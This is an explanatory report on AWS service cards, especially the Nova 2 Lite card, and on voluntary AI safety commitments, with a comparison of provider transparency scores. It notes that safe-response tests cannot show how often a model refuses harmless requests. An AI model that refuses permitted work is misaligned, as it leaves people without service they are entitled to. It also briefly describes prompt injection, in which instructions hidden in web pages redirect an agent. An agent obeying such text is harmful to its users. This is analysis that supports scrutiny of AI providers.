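# AI service cards and voluntary safety commitments as transparency instruments

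## What are AI service cards and voluntary safety commitments?

An AI service card is a public document in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains what one of its AI services or model families is for, where it works badly, how AWS designed and tested it, and how customers should deploy it. AWS released the first three cards in November 2022. A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its future conduct without being legally required to, such as a promise to let outsiders test a model before release. Companies use both to inform the public about their AI systems, and each company decides whether to publish or promise anything.

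A provider is a company that develops a model or service and offers it to others, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own product or work. For example, Amazon is the provider of Nova 2 Lite, a model that takes in text, images and video and produces text. A retailer that uses the model to write catalogue entries is a deployer.

### A description, a promise and a duty

A service card describes an AI product. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, calls such documents "largely descriptive": they explain how developers trained or tested a system, but not how it must behave. For instance, AWS states in its *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* card that it did not design the model to give specialised advice in fields such as medicine or law. This warns customers, but AWS has not promised that the model will refuse requests for a diagnosis.

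A voluntary safety commitment states what a company will do. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. After that date, anyone can ask whether they did. The accord provides no penalty if they did not, and it leaves the policing to the companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

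A transparency duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to the public, customers or a regulator, with a consequence for failing to do so. The EU's AI Act imposes several such duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks (often called foundation models). Article 53(1)(d) requires these providers to publish a training-data summary, which summarizes the content they used to train the model. The European Commission can fine providers that don't publish one.

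All three can appear in the same place. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports that Amazon's training-data summary for the model is on its AWS service card. AWS also cites its Frontier AI Safety Commitments in the card when it describes hiring outside firms for red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The card therefore contains a description AWS chose to write, a reference to a promise Amazon chose to make, and a summary EU law requires. To tell them apart, a customer has to ask whether Amazon was free to leave each one out.

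### From datasheets to service cards

The idea for this kind of document came from electronics. Manufacturers ship every component, even a simple capacitor, with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data used to train and test machine-learning models. Its template has questions about who created a dataset and why, what it contains, how it was collected and what it should be used for. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they opposed automating the process because they wanted the dataset's creators to stop and think. They also stated that a datasheet does not verify what is in a dataset.

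In August 2018, *FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, applied the idea to whole services, which customers call over the cloud without seeing what lies behind them. For example, a customer may submit a recording and get back a translation produced by several separate models. Documenting each model would leave the service as a whole undocumented. It would also miss failures that arise from combining the models, since safe components can add up to an unsafe system.

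Arnold and colleagues based their format on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport. The supplier tests its own product and declares in writing that it meets a standard. AI had no such standard, and they recognized that suppliers who choose their own metrics and test conditions may pick flattering ones, so they wanted the industry to codify both. They also wanted each FactSheet to be a permanent record, so that suppliers could add test results but never remove them. They proposed that FactSheets start out voluntary, expected peer pressure to make them a requirement in practice, and thought outside certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses, as it has for children's toys.

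Model cards came a few months later. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany each trained model. (People usually cite the paper as 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January.) They were partly responding to errors in commercial face-analysis systems that nobody had documented before customers began using them. Researchers had found that these systems worked almost perfectly on lighter-skinned men, while error rates for darker-skinned women reached 33%, in figures that Gebru and colleagues cite. Mitchell and colleagues therefore centred the card on test results broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex.

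"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections, of which the one on training data is weaker than the others. It concedes that this disclosure "may not be possible to provide in practice" and asks only for a minimum. It adds that a card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Years before the commercial race over large language models, the best-known template in the field therefore already excused providers from the disclosure that the EU would later make compulsory.

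Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers had completed them unevenly, and only 37.8% of the evaluation sections that contained any text described the data used in the tests. Some AI companies now also publish system cards, which are longer, usually appear at a model's release, and cover its safety testing and safeguards. All of these documents can be called provider documentation.

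AWS adopted the practice late, announcing its first three cards on 30 November 2022 at its annual conference in Las Vegas (AWS, 2022). They covered face matching in Amazon Rekognition, identity document reading in Textract, and transcription of US English recordings in Amazon Transcribe. Like FactSheets, the cards described services. Each had four parts: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design considerations, and guidance on deployment and performance.

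A year later, AWS extended the cards to generative AI. *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation* announced a card for Titan Text, AWS's text-generating model, and four for other services. By July 2024, AWS had published more than ten cards, according to Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024). In December 2024, AWS added a larger batch for the first Nova models, which generate text, images and video, and for two more Titan models. The Nova 2 Lite card applies to the release current on 2 December 2025.

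Amazon uses these names less consistently than this history suggests. AWS also publishes a short page on Nova 2 Lite that it labels a model card, which links to the longer document as the "model/service card". A third document, Amazon's "Technical Report and Model Card", covers the whole Nova 2 family.

### Why AWS published them

AWS wrote at the launch that it introduced the cards because customers wanted to know that the company had developed its technology responsibly, and wanted help using it responsibly themselves. In *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Innovation*, Nicole Foster, who directs AWS's public policy on AI, presented the cards alongside the company's talks with lawmakers and argued that any regulation should separate high-risk uses of AI from the low-risk majority.

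In *Amazon to warn customers on limitations of its AI*, the Reuters reporters Dastin and Dave (2022) described the cards as an attempt to change the impression that Amazon cared less about AI ethics than its peers did. In 2019 Amazon had disputed a study that found Rekognition, its facial recognition software, struggled to identify the gender of people with darker skin, and in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, it suspended police use of the software. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that Amazon had fallen behind Microsoft and Google on responsible AI and had realised that it would not be competitive without transparency.

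These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside Amazon has the evidence to rank them. Amazon's decision to start with software that touched on sensitive demographic questions does fit the reputational explanation. Michael Kearns, a University of Pennsylvania professor who also works as a scholar at Amazon, told Dastin and Dave that the cards followed internal audits for privacy and fairness and came when regulation was approaching. Jessica Newman, who directed an AI security programme at Berkeley, thought the public should not have to depend on companies' goodwill for basic details of such influential systems.

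### The main voluntary commitments

Amazon has joined most of the large collective promises of the past few years, though not the latest.

- July 2023: the White House Voluntary AI Commitments, which Amazon and six other companies made on testing, security and public reporting.
- October 2023: the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- February 2024: an accord at the Munich Security Conference against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. Amazon joined.
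- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul. Signatories, Amazon among them, promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.
- July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose models may sign to help show that they meet the AI Act.
- February 2026: the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two promises, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They concern measuring how people use AI in the economy and evaluating models across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon among the signatories.
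- September 2026: the White House accord on audits and internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, name the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

### Four readers

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would serve many kinds of readers, from software developers to the "impacted individuals" who might use a card to pursue a remedy. Most readers fall into four groups that need different facts: deployers, people the system affects, researchers and regulators.

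Suppose a letting agency in Warsaw wants to use Nova 2 Lite to sort and answer tenants' complaints in Polish. Before it signs up, the agency needs to know whether the model and its safety filters work in Polish. It can get a fairly good answer from the service card. AWS writes there that the model supports over 200 languages, but that it optimised the model for fifteen and intends the guardrails only for those fifteen, which do not include Polish.

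A tenant whose complaint about a broken boiler produced no result needs different information. She needs to know that software read her message and whom she can ask to review it again. Only the agency can tell her this, because AWS does not know she exists and so cannot put it in any card.

A researcher who suspects that the model misreads Polish complaints more often than English ones needs the error rate in each language, the test prompts and the scoring rule. A regulator investigating the case would want the same information, plus AWS's internal records showing what the company knew about performance in Polish when it sold the service and which safeguards it had left to the agency. The sentence about fifteen languages may help the agency avoid a bad purchase, but it is of very little use to anyone else involved.

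### Four tests

Four questions help any of these readers judge how useful a disclosure is to them, whether it is a service card, a voluntary commitment or a legal filing.

1. Who and what does it cover? The Nova 2 Lite card covers the model as customers reach it through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS platform that rents out access to models. AWS warns that parts of the card do not apply to versions that customers have adapted, or to the models on Amazon's public Nova website. For a commitment, the list of signatories matters most. Amazon's absence from the September 2026 accord means that the accord's audits do not reach Nova 2 Lite at all.

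2. How specific is the content? A useful check is whether the statement could turn out to be false. AWS describes the model's training data as curated from a variety of sources, including licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data. Almost any large commercial model would fit that description. Compare a safe-response rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives an answer that graders judge safe. If the provider states the rate, the prompts and the grading method, it has said something that others can find to be wrong.

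3. Can an outsider check it? Anyone with an AWS account can query Nova 2 Lite and measure how it performs, and AWS urges customers to do so with their own material. Repeating AWS's own tests is harder, because AWS ran many of them on proprietary datasets. Arnold and colleagues thought that customers could reproduce a supplier's results if the supplier defined its metrics precisely enough, which would avoid the burden of third-party testing. That works only if customers also have the test data. And some facts, such as what went into the training data or what the red teams found, are out of reach for anyone who merely uses the model.

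4. What happens if it is missing or false? A company that publishes no card may lose some customers' trust. A false card is riskier, since laws against misleading statements can apply to documents that nobody had to publish. A company that breaks the September 2026 accord has broken a promise that its backers call "morally binding", and the accord adds nothing to the embarrassment. A provider that withholds its training-data summary has broken the law.

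## What does an AI service card tell a customer?

The Nova 2 Lite card is several thousand words long and has the usual four parts. Nearly all of it is description and advice, and only three sentences report measurements of how the model behaves.

### The four parts

In the overview, AWS calls an answer "effective" if a skilled human evaluator decides that it doesn't contradict the prompt, contains nothing toxic or unsafe, includes all the key information and reads coherently. The model's effectiveness in a particular use is the percentage of inputs that get an effective answer. AWS doesn't publish that percentage for any use. It asks customers to write their own criteria, have several people judge each answer, and calculate their own score.

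AWS's worked example is a good argument for customers writing their own criteria. In it, a retailer wants to turn suppliers' feature lists into catalogue entries, and AWS notes that shoppers want these to be "unembellished". Given the features of a box of bin bags, the model calls them "a great option for food waste disposal". AWS passes this answer on all four of its criteria, but none of them covers embellishment, so a retailer that cared about it would need to add a fifth.

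The second part covers intended uses and limitations. The model can take in a document of up to 400 pages or a 90-minute video. AWS warns that its answers may sound more confident than they should, and that small changes to the wording of a prompt can change the answer. The card has a heading called "Knowledge Cutoff Date", but AWS gives no date under it. Customers have to find the date, October 2025, on the short technical page that AWS also calls a model card.

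This part also covers "extended thinking", a setting in which the model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Customers pay for these steps as they do for the answer, but see only the word "REDACTED" in their place. AWS advises anyone who needs to see the reasoning for debugging or auditing to consider this carefully. A bank, for example, couldn't use the hidden steps to explain why the model flagged a transaction. AWS suggests elsewhere in the card that customers prompt the model to set out its steps, but nothing guarantees that those steps match the hidden ones.

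In the design section, AWS describes how it built and tested the model. When a customer sends a prompt, the service filters it, may add material such as web search results, generates an answer, filters the answer and returns it. Readers need to consider the filters when interpreting the test results, because a response can be safe due to the model itself or because a filter blocked unsafe content.

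The last part gives advice on deployment. AWS explains settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. It recommends human review of decisions that affect someone's rights or access to essential services. It also recommends retesting when it updates the model or when customers change their prompts, and it promises to notify customers of new versions and give them time to migrate.

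### The responsible-AI dimensions

Most of the design part follows AWS's list of "dimensions of responsible AI." The glossary groups them under eight headings, but in the body of the card AWS splits some of those headings and adds intellectual property.

| Dimension | What AWS tells the customer |
|---|---|
| Controllability | AWS steers the model mainly through its training data and its filters. |
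| Safety | AWS designed the model to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb. Automated systems look for misuse and for child sexual abuse images, which AWS may report to the authorities. AWS gives two test results. |
| Fairness | AWS wants the model to work well for varied customers and to avoid stereotypes. It gives one test result. |
| Veracity | Answers may contradict the prompt or established facts, or leave things out. Giving the model documents to draw on may help, but errors remain possible. |
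| Robustness | AWS tests whether small changes in wording change the answer. |
| Explainability | Customers can prompt the model to set out its steps, or connect it to documents so that they can trace where information came from. |
| Privacy | AWS doesn't store or review prompts and answers, and doesn't train its models on them. |
| Security | AWS encrypts customer data. Customers can control access, use their own encryption keys and keep logs. |
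| Intellectual property | AWS covers customers against infringement claims over the model's output, without a cap. |
| Transparency | AWS lists where else to find information, and suggests that customers consider telling people that they use AI. |
| Governance | AWS lists internal practices such as design consultations, expert assessments and routine testing. |

Some of these entries reveal much more about this model than others. The governance paragraph also appears, almost word for word, in AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, a 2022 card for software that reads identity documents. The privacy and intellectual property entries, however, are specific enough to affect a purchase, and AWS supports them by citing its service terms.

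### Three test results

AWS reports three safe-response rates, all from its own proprietary datasets. Multiplying them out gives the number of failures.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Safe responses | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to elicit harmful answers, for example about self-harm or animal abuse | 6,400 | over 98% | fewer than 128 |
| Toxic, for example gore, insults or hate symbols | 8,500 | over 95% | fewer than 425 |
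| Designed to elicit biased answers, for example stereotypes | 1,400 | 95.8% | about 59 |

The third result includes enough detail for a reader to calculate its sampling error, which is how far the figure might have moved if AWS had used a different 1,400 prompts of the same kind. The standard error is √(0.958 × 0.042 / 1,400), or about 0.54 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about one percentage point either way. This assumes that the prompts are independent. If AWS wrote many of them as variations on a few themes, the true margin is wider.

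One percentage point isn't much. The real trouble starts when a deployer tries to apply the figure to its own product, because its failure rate depends on what its users ask:

*overall failure rate = (share of prompts that seek harm × failure rate on those) + (share of ordinary prompts × failure rate on those)*

AWS's figures help estimate only one of these terms, the failure rate on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Suppose a shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages a month and fails on 4.2% of such prompts. The shop gets about four unsafe answers a month if one message in a thousand is of this kind, and 210 if one in twenty is. Neither number includes failures on ordinary messages, such as giving the wrong opening hours or leaving out an allergen, which most shops should probably worry about more.

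Even on harmful prompts, the deployer's rate could be quite different from AWS's. The deployer's users will write different prompts, perhaps in a language the model handles less well, and AWS doesn't break its results down by language. The deployer may also be running a different system. AWS attributes the toxicity result to the model's "end-to-end guardrails" and the other two to Nova 2 Lite, without explaining whether the filters were on. A company that fine-tunes the model or connects it to its own database is using a system AWS didn't test.

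Users can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting an unsafe answer, someone who made ten attempts would have an 18% chance of getting at least one.

A model that refused every request would score 100% on all three tests. AWS writes that it also tests the model on harmless prompts, but it gives no results for them. A customer therefore can't tell from the card how often the model would refuse a harmless request, such as a kitchenware shop's request to describe a knife.

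### Claims without numbers

On veracity, AWS states that it tested the models' general knowledge on several datasets and that they "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations of large language models technology". It's hard to think of a result that would contradict this claim. Yet Amazon published some figures in its technical report on the Nova 2 family. Nova 2 Lite scored 80.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, slightly below two competitors of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini (83.7%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (83.2%).

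AWS explains how it measures robustness but doesn't publish the score. It rewrites each test prompt in ways that preserve the meaning, and counts a prompt as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. This is a strict standard. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get ten out of ten right only about 60% of the time. AWS also doesn't publish the number of versions, so a customer can't use the definition to estimate how well the model did.

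The claim with the most at stake is AWS's statement that it sees "no indications" that the model increases access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, compared with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., January 2026), by Amazon's own safety researchers, gives a more complicated account. It describes a study of nearly 800 participants by an outside assessor, Nemesys Insights. Nemesys concluded that the model was below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold, which a model crosses if it gives a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. But Nemesys also found "a meaningful performance uplift in the radiological domain", where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack.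 Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

Krishna and colleagues also report that the model scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%.

These findings don't strictly contradict the card. AWS's sentence is about access to information, and a model can help people use information they could have found anyway. Amazon was also still assessing the model at launch. But AWS has left the sentence in place, and a customer who relies on the card won't learn that the testers found a problem that Amazon thought worth fixing.

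AWS is more cautious in some cards than in others. *Amazon Nova Act* covers an agent that operates a web browser and runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. In that card, AWS admits it can't guarantee that the agent will resist every prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In the Nova 2 Lite card, which has the same date, AWS writes that filtering "protects against indirect prompt injection" when the model searches the web, and adds no such warning.

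AWS gives less detail about test results in the Nova Act card, though. It reports that the agent blocks 96.4% of harmful prompts and 99.5% of prompts that promote stereotypes, but not how many prompts it used. A rate of 99.5% could mean one failure in 200 prompts or 100 in 20,000, and the smaller test would be much weaker evidence.

### What AWS leaves to its customers

AWS calls safety "a shared responsibility". AWS is responsible for the model, the built-in filters and the infrastructure. The customer has to test the finished application, add any further safeguards, and decide whether the results are good enough.

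The card uses softer wording for duties that more directly involve the people affected. If the model contributes to "consequential decisions", customers "must" evaluate the risks and put appropriate human oversight in place. Later in the card, AWS writes that human review of such decisions "should" be part of the process "where appropriate". Customers "should consider" telling people that AI was involved, again where appropriate. AWS therefore doesn't require the letting agency to tell the tenant with the broken boiler that software sorted the complaint.

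AWS gives two reasons for leaving testing to customers. Customers know best which prompts and answers represent their use, and different models may need differently worded prompts, so a fair test requires some prompt tuning. AWS gives the example of two companies that use the model to summarize meetings. One gives it automatic transcripts, with transcription errors and digressions, and the other gives it notes that participants typed. The model will make different mistakes for each company, so no single performance figure from AWS could be accurate for both.

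Privacy is another reason. AWS doesn't review prompts or answers, and its misuse detection is fully automated. Most companies would want it that way, but it means AWS can't see whether the model is giving a customer's users bad answers, while the customer can.

Good testing is expensive for customers. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a test of *n* prompts produces no failures, you can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts, a customer needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. If three people judge each answer, that's 9,000 judgements. A hospital group can pay for this, but a letting agency with six employees probably can't. Customers also repeat each other's work. A customer that finds a fault can only add a filter, reword its prompts or fine-tune the model and then test everything again, or buy something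 else.

AWS's reasons are convincing for properties that depend on how the model is used, such as the accuracy of catalogue entries, but much less so for properties that every customer's copy of the model shares. AWS already computes a robustness score, and if it tests in several languages, as it states in the card, it can work out a safe-response rate for each. Publishing these once would take AWS very little effort and save its customers a lot of duplicated testing.

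### Cards for narrow services

AWS can report accuracy much more directly when a service does only one thing. Textract AnalyzeID reads US driving licences and passports and sorts the text into 21 possible fields, such as name and document number. For its test images, AWS has a correct value for each field, which a person has checked, so every field that the software extracts is either a hit or a miss. AWS summarizes the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted fields that are correct) with recall (the share of correct fields that the software found):

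*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

On licences from all 50 states, the lowest score was 95% for any state and 99% for any group defined by age, veteran status or length of surname. AWS published these worst results, which are more useful to a buyer than an average. If precision and recall are about equal, a bank that uses the software to enrol customers should expect errors in roughly one field in twenty in the worst state, and can plan its manual checks around that rate. The software also attaches a confidence score to each field. If the bank sets a higher threshold, it gets fewer wrong entries but more gaps.

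The AnalyzeID card still has weaknesses. The dataset is internal, and AWS doesn't give its size or name the state with the worst results. AWS also warns that results will vary with image quality, so a licence held up to a webcam may give more errors than one placed in a scanner.

HealthScribe turns recordings of medical consultations into transcripts and draft clinical notes. It is a harder case because a note, unlike a transcript, has no single correct version. AWS therefore had clinicians extract the facts that a note should contain, and checked the notes against the transcripts for errors. On scripted conversations, the F1 score for recognizing words was at least 84% in each of 28 demographic groups. The F1 score for the facts in the notes was 72%.

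Summaries that omitted more than a quarter of the facts and were wrong at the same rate would score 72%. AWS tells customers not to use HealthScribe to fully automate clinical notes, and customers can see why from the score. The Nova 2 Lite card has similar warnings about human oversight, but no figure that customers could use to judge how seriously to take them.

HealthScribe uses generative AI, as Nova 2 Lite does, but AWS could measure it because AWS fixed the task first. No single accuracy figure could cover everything people do with a general-purpose model, but AWS could report results for a few common tasks. Amazon already does this in the technical report. On a test of extracting key information from documents, Nova 2 Lite scored 62.1%, against 53.1% for GPT-5 Mini and 50.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Amazon had people correct the test's answer key and published the corrected version, so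 outsiders can repeat the test. These results are more useful to a company that wants to process forms than any number in the service card.

### Using the card to make a purchase

The card is most useful for ruling out unsuitable uses. The letting agency in Warsaw already has one reason to hesitate, since the guardrails aren't meant for Polish. Another is that AWS didn't design the model to give legal advice, and tenants' complaints often call for it, for example when a tenant asks whether they can withhold rent until someone fixes the boiler. The agency could drop the model, or use it only to sort complaints by urgency and have its staff write the replies.

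A customer that goes ahead can ask AWS about what the card leaves out, such as the safe-response rate in Polish, whether the filters were on during AWS's tests, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. A large customer has a decent chance of getting answers from its account manager, but a small agency may have to find out for itself.

Either way, the agency needs to run its own test. It could take 1,000 past complaints, remove the names, and have employees mark which were urgent. If 300 were urgent and the model catches them all, the agency can be fairly confident that the model misses fewer than one urgent complaint in a hundred. It should run a competing model on the same complaints, because AWS's 98% isn't comparable with another company's figure from different prompts.

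A deployer may also have to explain the model to its own users, and the card gives it limited help. The University of Florida, which offers Nova 2 Lite through its AI service, cites the card as a reference and lists the model's training data as "Not Disclosed". However, AIAL notes that the card now includes Amazon's training-data summary.

The agency should also check how long the model will be available, which the card doesn't cover. On a separate page, AWS lists an end of life "no sooner than" 2 December 2026, which has now passed, and a legacy period of at least six months. AWS hasn't set a retirement date and still markets the model, but Amazon has begun to wind down most of the Nova line, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December, Amazon released a new model, Ergo (Amazon, 2026). It was built for software engineering and agents (Herrera, 2026), so it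 isn't an obvious replacement for a cheap model that sorts complaints. An agency that signs up now should keep its 1,000 test complaints, since it may need them to choose another model within a year or two.

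## What do service cards leave out, and do other providers disclose more?

AWS's cards give very little information about how Amazon built its models, and most of Amazon's competitors disclose no more. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT of how much AI companies make public about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, including Amazon, on 100 indicators.

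### How the index works

Each indicator is a question, and a company earns one point for a sufficient answer and nothing for a partial one. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. The standard for a point is quite exact. For training compute, for example, a company has to state the number of calculations to one significant figure and explain how it measured them.

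Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven, including Amazon, agreed to write reports answering every question within four to six weeks. The researchers wrote reports for six more, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, and used an AI agent to search the same sources for anything they had missed. The other ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined or didn't reply.

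Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could clarify or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

A score therefore reflects effort as well as openness. When the researchers asked about the stages of its model's release, Amazon first answered "No disclosure". It later added that customers had tried the model in a private beta for four or five weeks, and got the point. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those written by the researchers, partly because companies used them to publish facts that nobody outside could have found. (Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general.)

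A company can behave badly and still score well as long as it tells the public what it does, because some points are given for admissions. Amazon, for example, gained a point by stating that it didn't coordinate evaluations with any government body.

### Amazon's 39 points

The researchers scored Amazon on Nova Premier, its flagship in May 2025. Nova Premier is larger than Nova 2 Lite and from an earlier generation, so the results may not apply to Nova 2 Lite.

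The *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) contains Amazon's answers and the scorers' decisions. The first 25 points concern data and compute, and Amazon earned four of them. It earned these for naming the ways it acquires data, giving a purpose for its synthetic data, listing its data processing methods, and identifying its compute supplier, which was its own cloud business, AWS.

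Several of the other 21 answers gave related information but not what was asked. Asked for the size of the training data, Amazon instead gave the amount of text the model can take in at once. It mentioned a licensing deal with the New York Times but didn't say whether it had others. It listed three types of chip but not how many it used. It named the fifteen languages it had emphasised but not their proportions in the data. Those proportions would have been useful to the letting agency in Warsaw, because a model trained on very little Polish will probably be worse at reading complaints in it.

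Amazon gained two more upstream points for describing its stages of training and their objectives. It did better on the rest of the index.

| Group | Indicators | Amazon | Mean of 13 companies | Median | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 6 | 9.2 | 6 | 34 |
| Model | 30 | 15 | 13.8 | 13 | 28 |
| Downstream | 36 | 18 | 17.8 | 18 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 39 | 40.7 | 35 | 95 |

Amazon is close to the middle in every group, but its downstream points are uneven. It got 17 of the 24 points for matters such as acceptable use, safeguards and reporting faults, but only one of the 12 for disclosing who uses the model, how much and to what effect. It lost the point for listing its commitments to governments because it left out the White House commitments of 2023.

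Amazon referred to its service cards in four answers, but only one point was clearly awarded for them, for listing the risks Amazon had considered. Amazon also cited the cards as guidance on responsible use, but the scorers awarded that point for a separate AWS policy. They gave no point for the feedback form in the card because Amazon didn't publish a summary of the feedback.

The fourth answer concerned test results. AWS reported in the Nova Premier card that its Nova models gave safe responses to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts, and Amazon published scores for severe risks in a separate assessment. But Amazon had listed five kinds of risk and published no figures for fairness, robustness or privacy, so the scorers did not award the point.

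By comparison, Amazon's frontier safety framework brought it three points, and so did its descriptions of a single system that automatically detects abuse.

One point is harsh for such a long document, and partly unfair. Some of Amazon's other answers repeat wording from the cards, such as the vague sentence about sources of training data. Most of a card is advice to deployers, for which the index has only one indicator. The index has an indicator for Amazon's organisation chart but none for how often a model refuses harmless requests, which most shops would care about more. Still, a customer will probably look at the card first, and most of the information that earned Amazon its points is in a technical report, a user guide, a bug-bounty page, security bulletins and various policies.

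Nobody has scored Nova 2 Lite. AWS now publishes a fairness result, which would bring the kinds of risk covered to three out of five, but the point requires results at release, and Amazon's assessment of severe risks came out a month after launch. The training-data summary could earn a few upstream points. Nova 2 Lite might not get the point Nova Premier got for letting users ask to see its intermediate reasoning, because Nova 2 Lite's extended thinking is redacted.

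### How the companies compare

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Sells mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | businesses |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | small fall | businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | both |
| Google | 41 | −6 | both |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | both |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | consumers |
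| Alibaba | 26 | new | both |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | both |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | consumers |
| xAI | 14 | new | both |

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. This explanation fits IBM, but Amazon also sells to businesses and scored slightly below the overall mean. The group has only four companies, so the choices of three of them could explain much of the pattern.

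The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable because the researchers wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, altered 36 and kept only nine. Many indicators became stricter. In earlier years, a company could get a point for describing a language model's capability as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) nevertheless cites the fall as evidence that companies haven't improved.

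The list of companies also changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points, and the company that led in 2024 with 85 wasn't in the 2025 edition. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by five or six points, about a third of the headline drop. Stricter questions could account for much of that smaller drop.

Some companies really did retreat. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of words) and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Amazon lost its point for explaining how it handles new versions. It had told the researchers in 2024 that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate, but in 2025 it answered that it had no public versioning protocol for Nova. (AWS makes the same promise to customers in the Nova 2 Lite card, so it may have lost that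 point through a careless answer.)

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoid the problem of changing criteria by applying 24 of the indicators from 2025 to 41 releases from 17 families of models that anyone can download. The 24 indicators all concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases within a family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Meta's Llama scored 10, then 6, then 8. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama and the proportion of each, but never gave an equivalent breakdown in its later reports.

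Some of these losses may be lapses in documentation, because Islam and Zaman gave no credit for information about an earlier model unless the developer stated that it still applied. But a researcher studying the new model can't assume that it was trained on the old data either.

Developers can let people download a model without disclosing how they made it. The 27 releases that came with little more than the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) averaged 5.2 points out of 24. By a rough count, Nova Premier would score about five on the same indicators, though Amazon keeps its weights private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

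### What each provider documents

Google publishes model cards, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards. Microsoft's closest equivalent to the service card is its Transparency Notes, which explain to customers how an AI service works and where it is likely to fail. Microsoft declined to take part in the index, so it isn't in the table below.

The table uses Wan and colleagues' findings for the flagship models of May 2025 (Nova Premier, Gemini 2.5, IBM's Granite 3.3, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4). *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for slightly later models (Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5), and the table's entries on severe risks for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic concern those models.

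| | Amazon | Google | IBM | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (sources and contents, 17 points) | 2 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Compute (9 points) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
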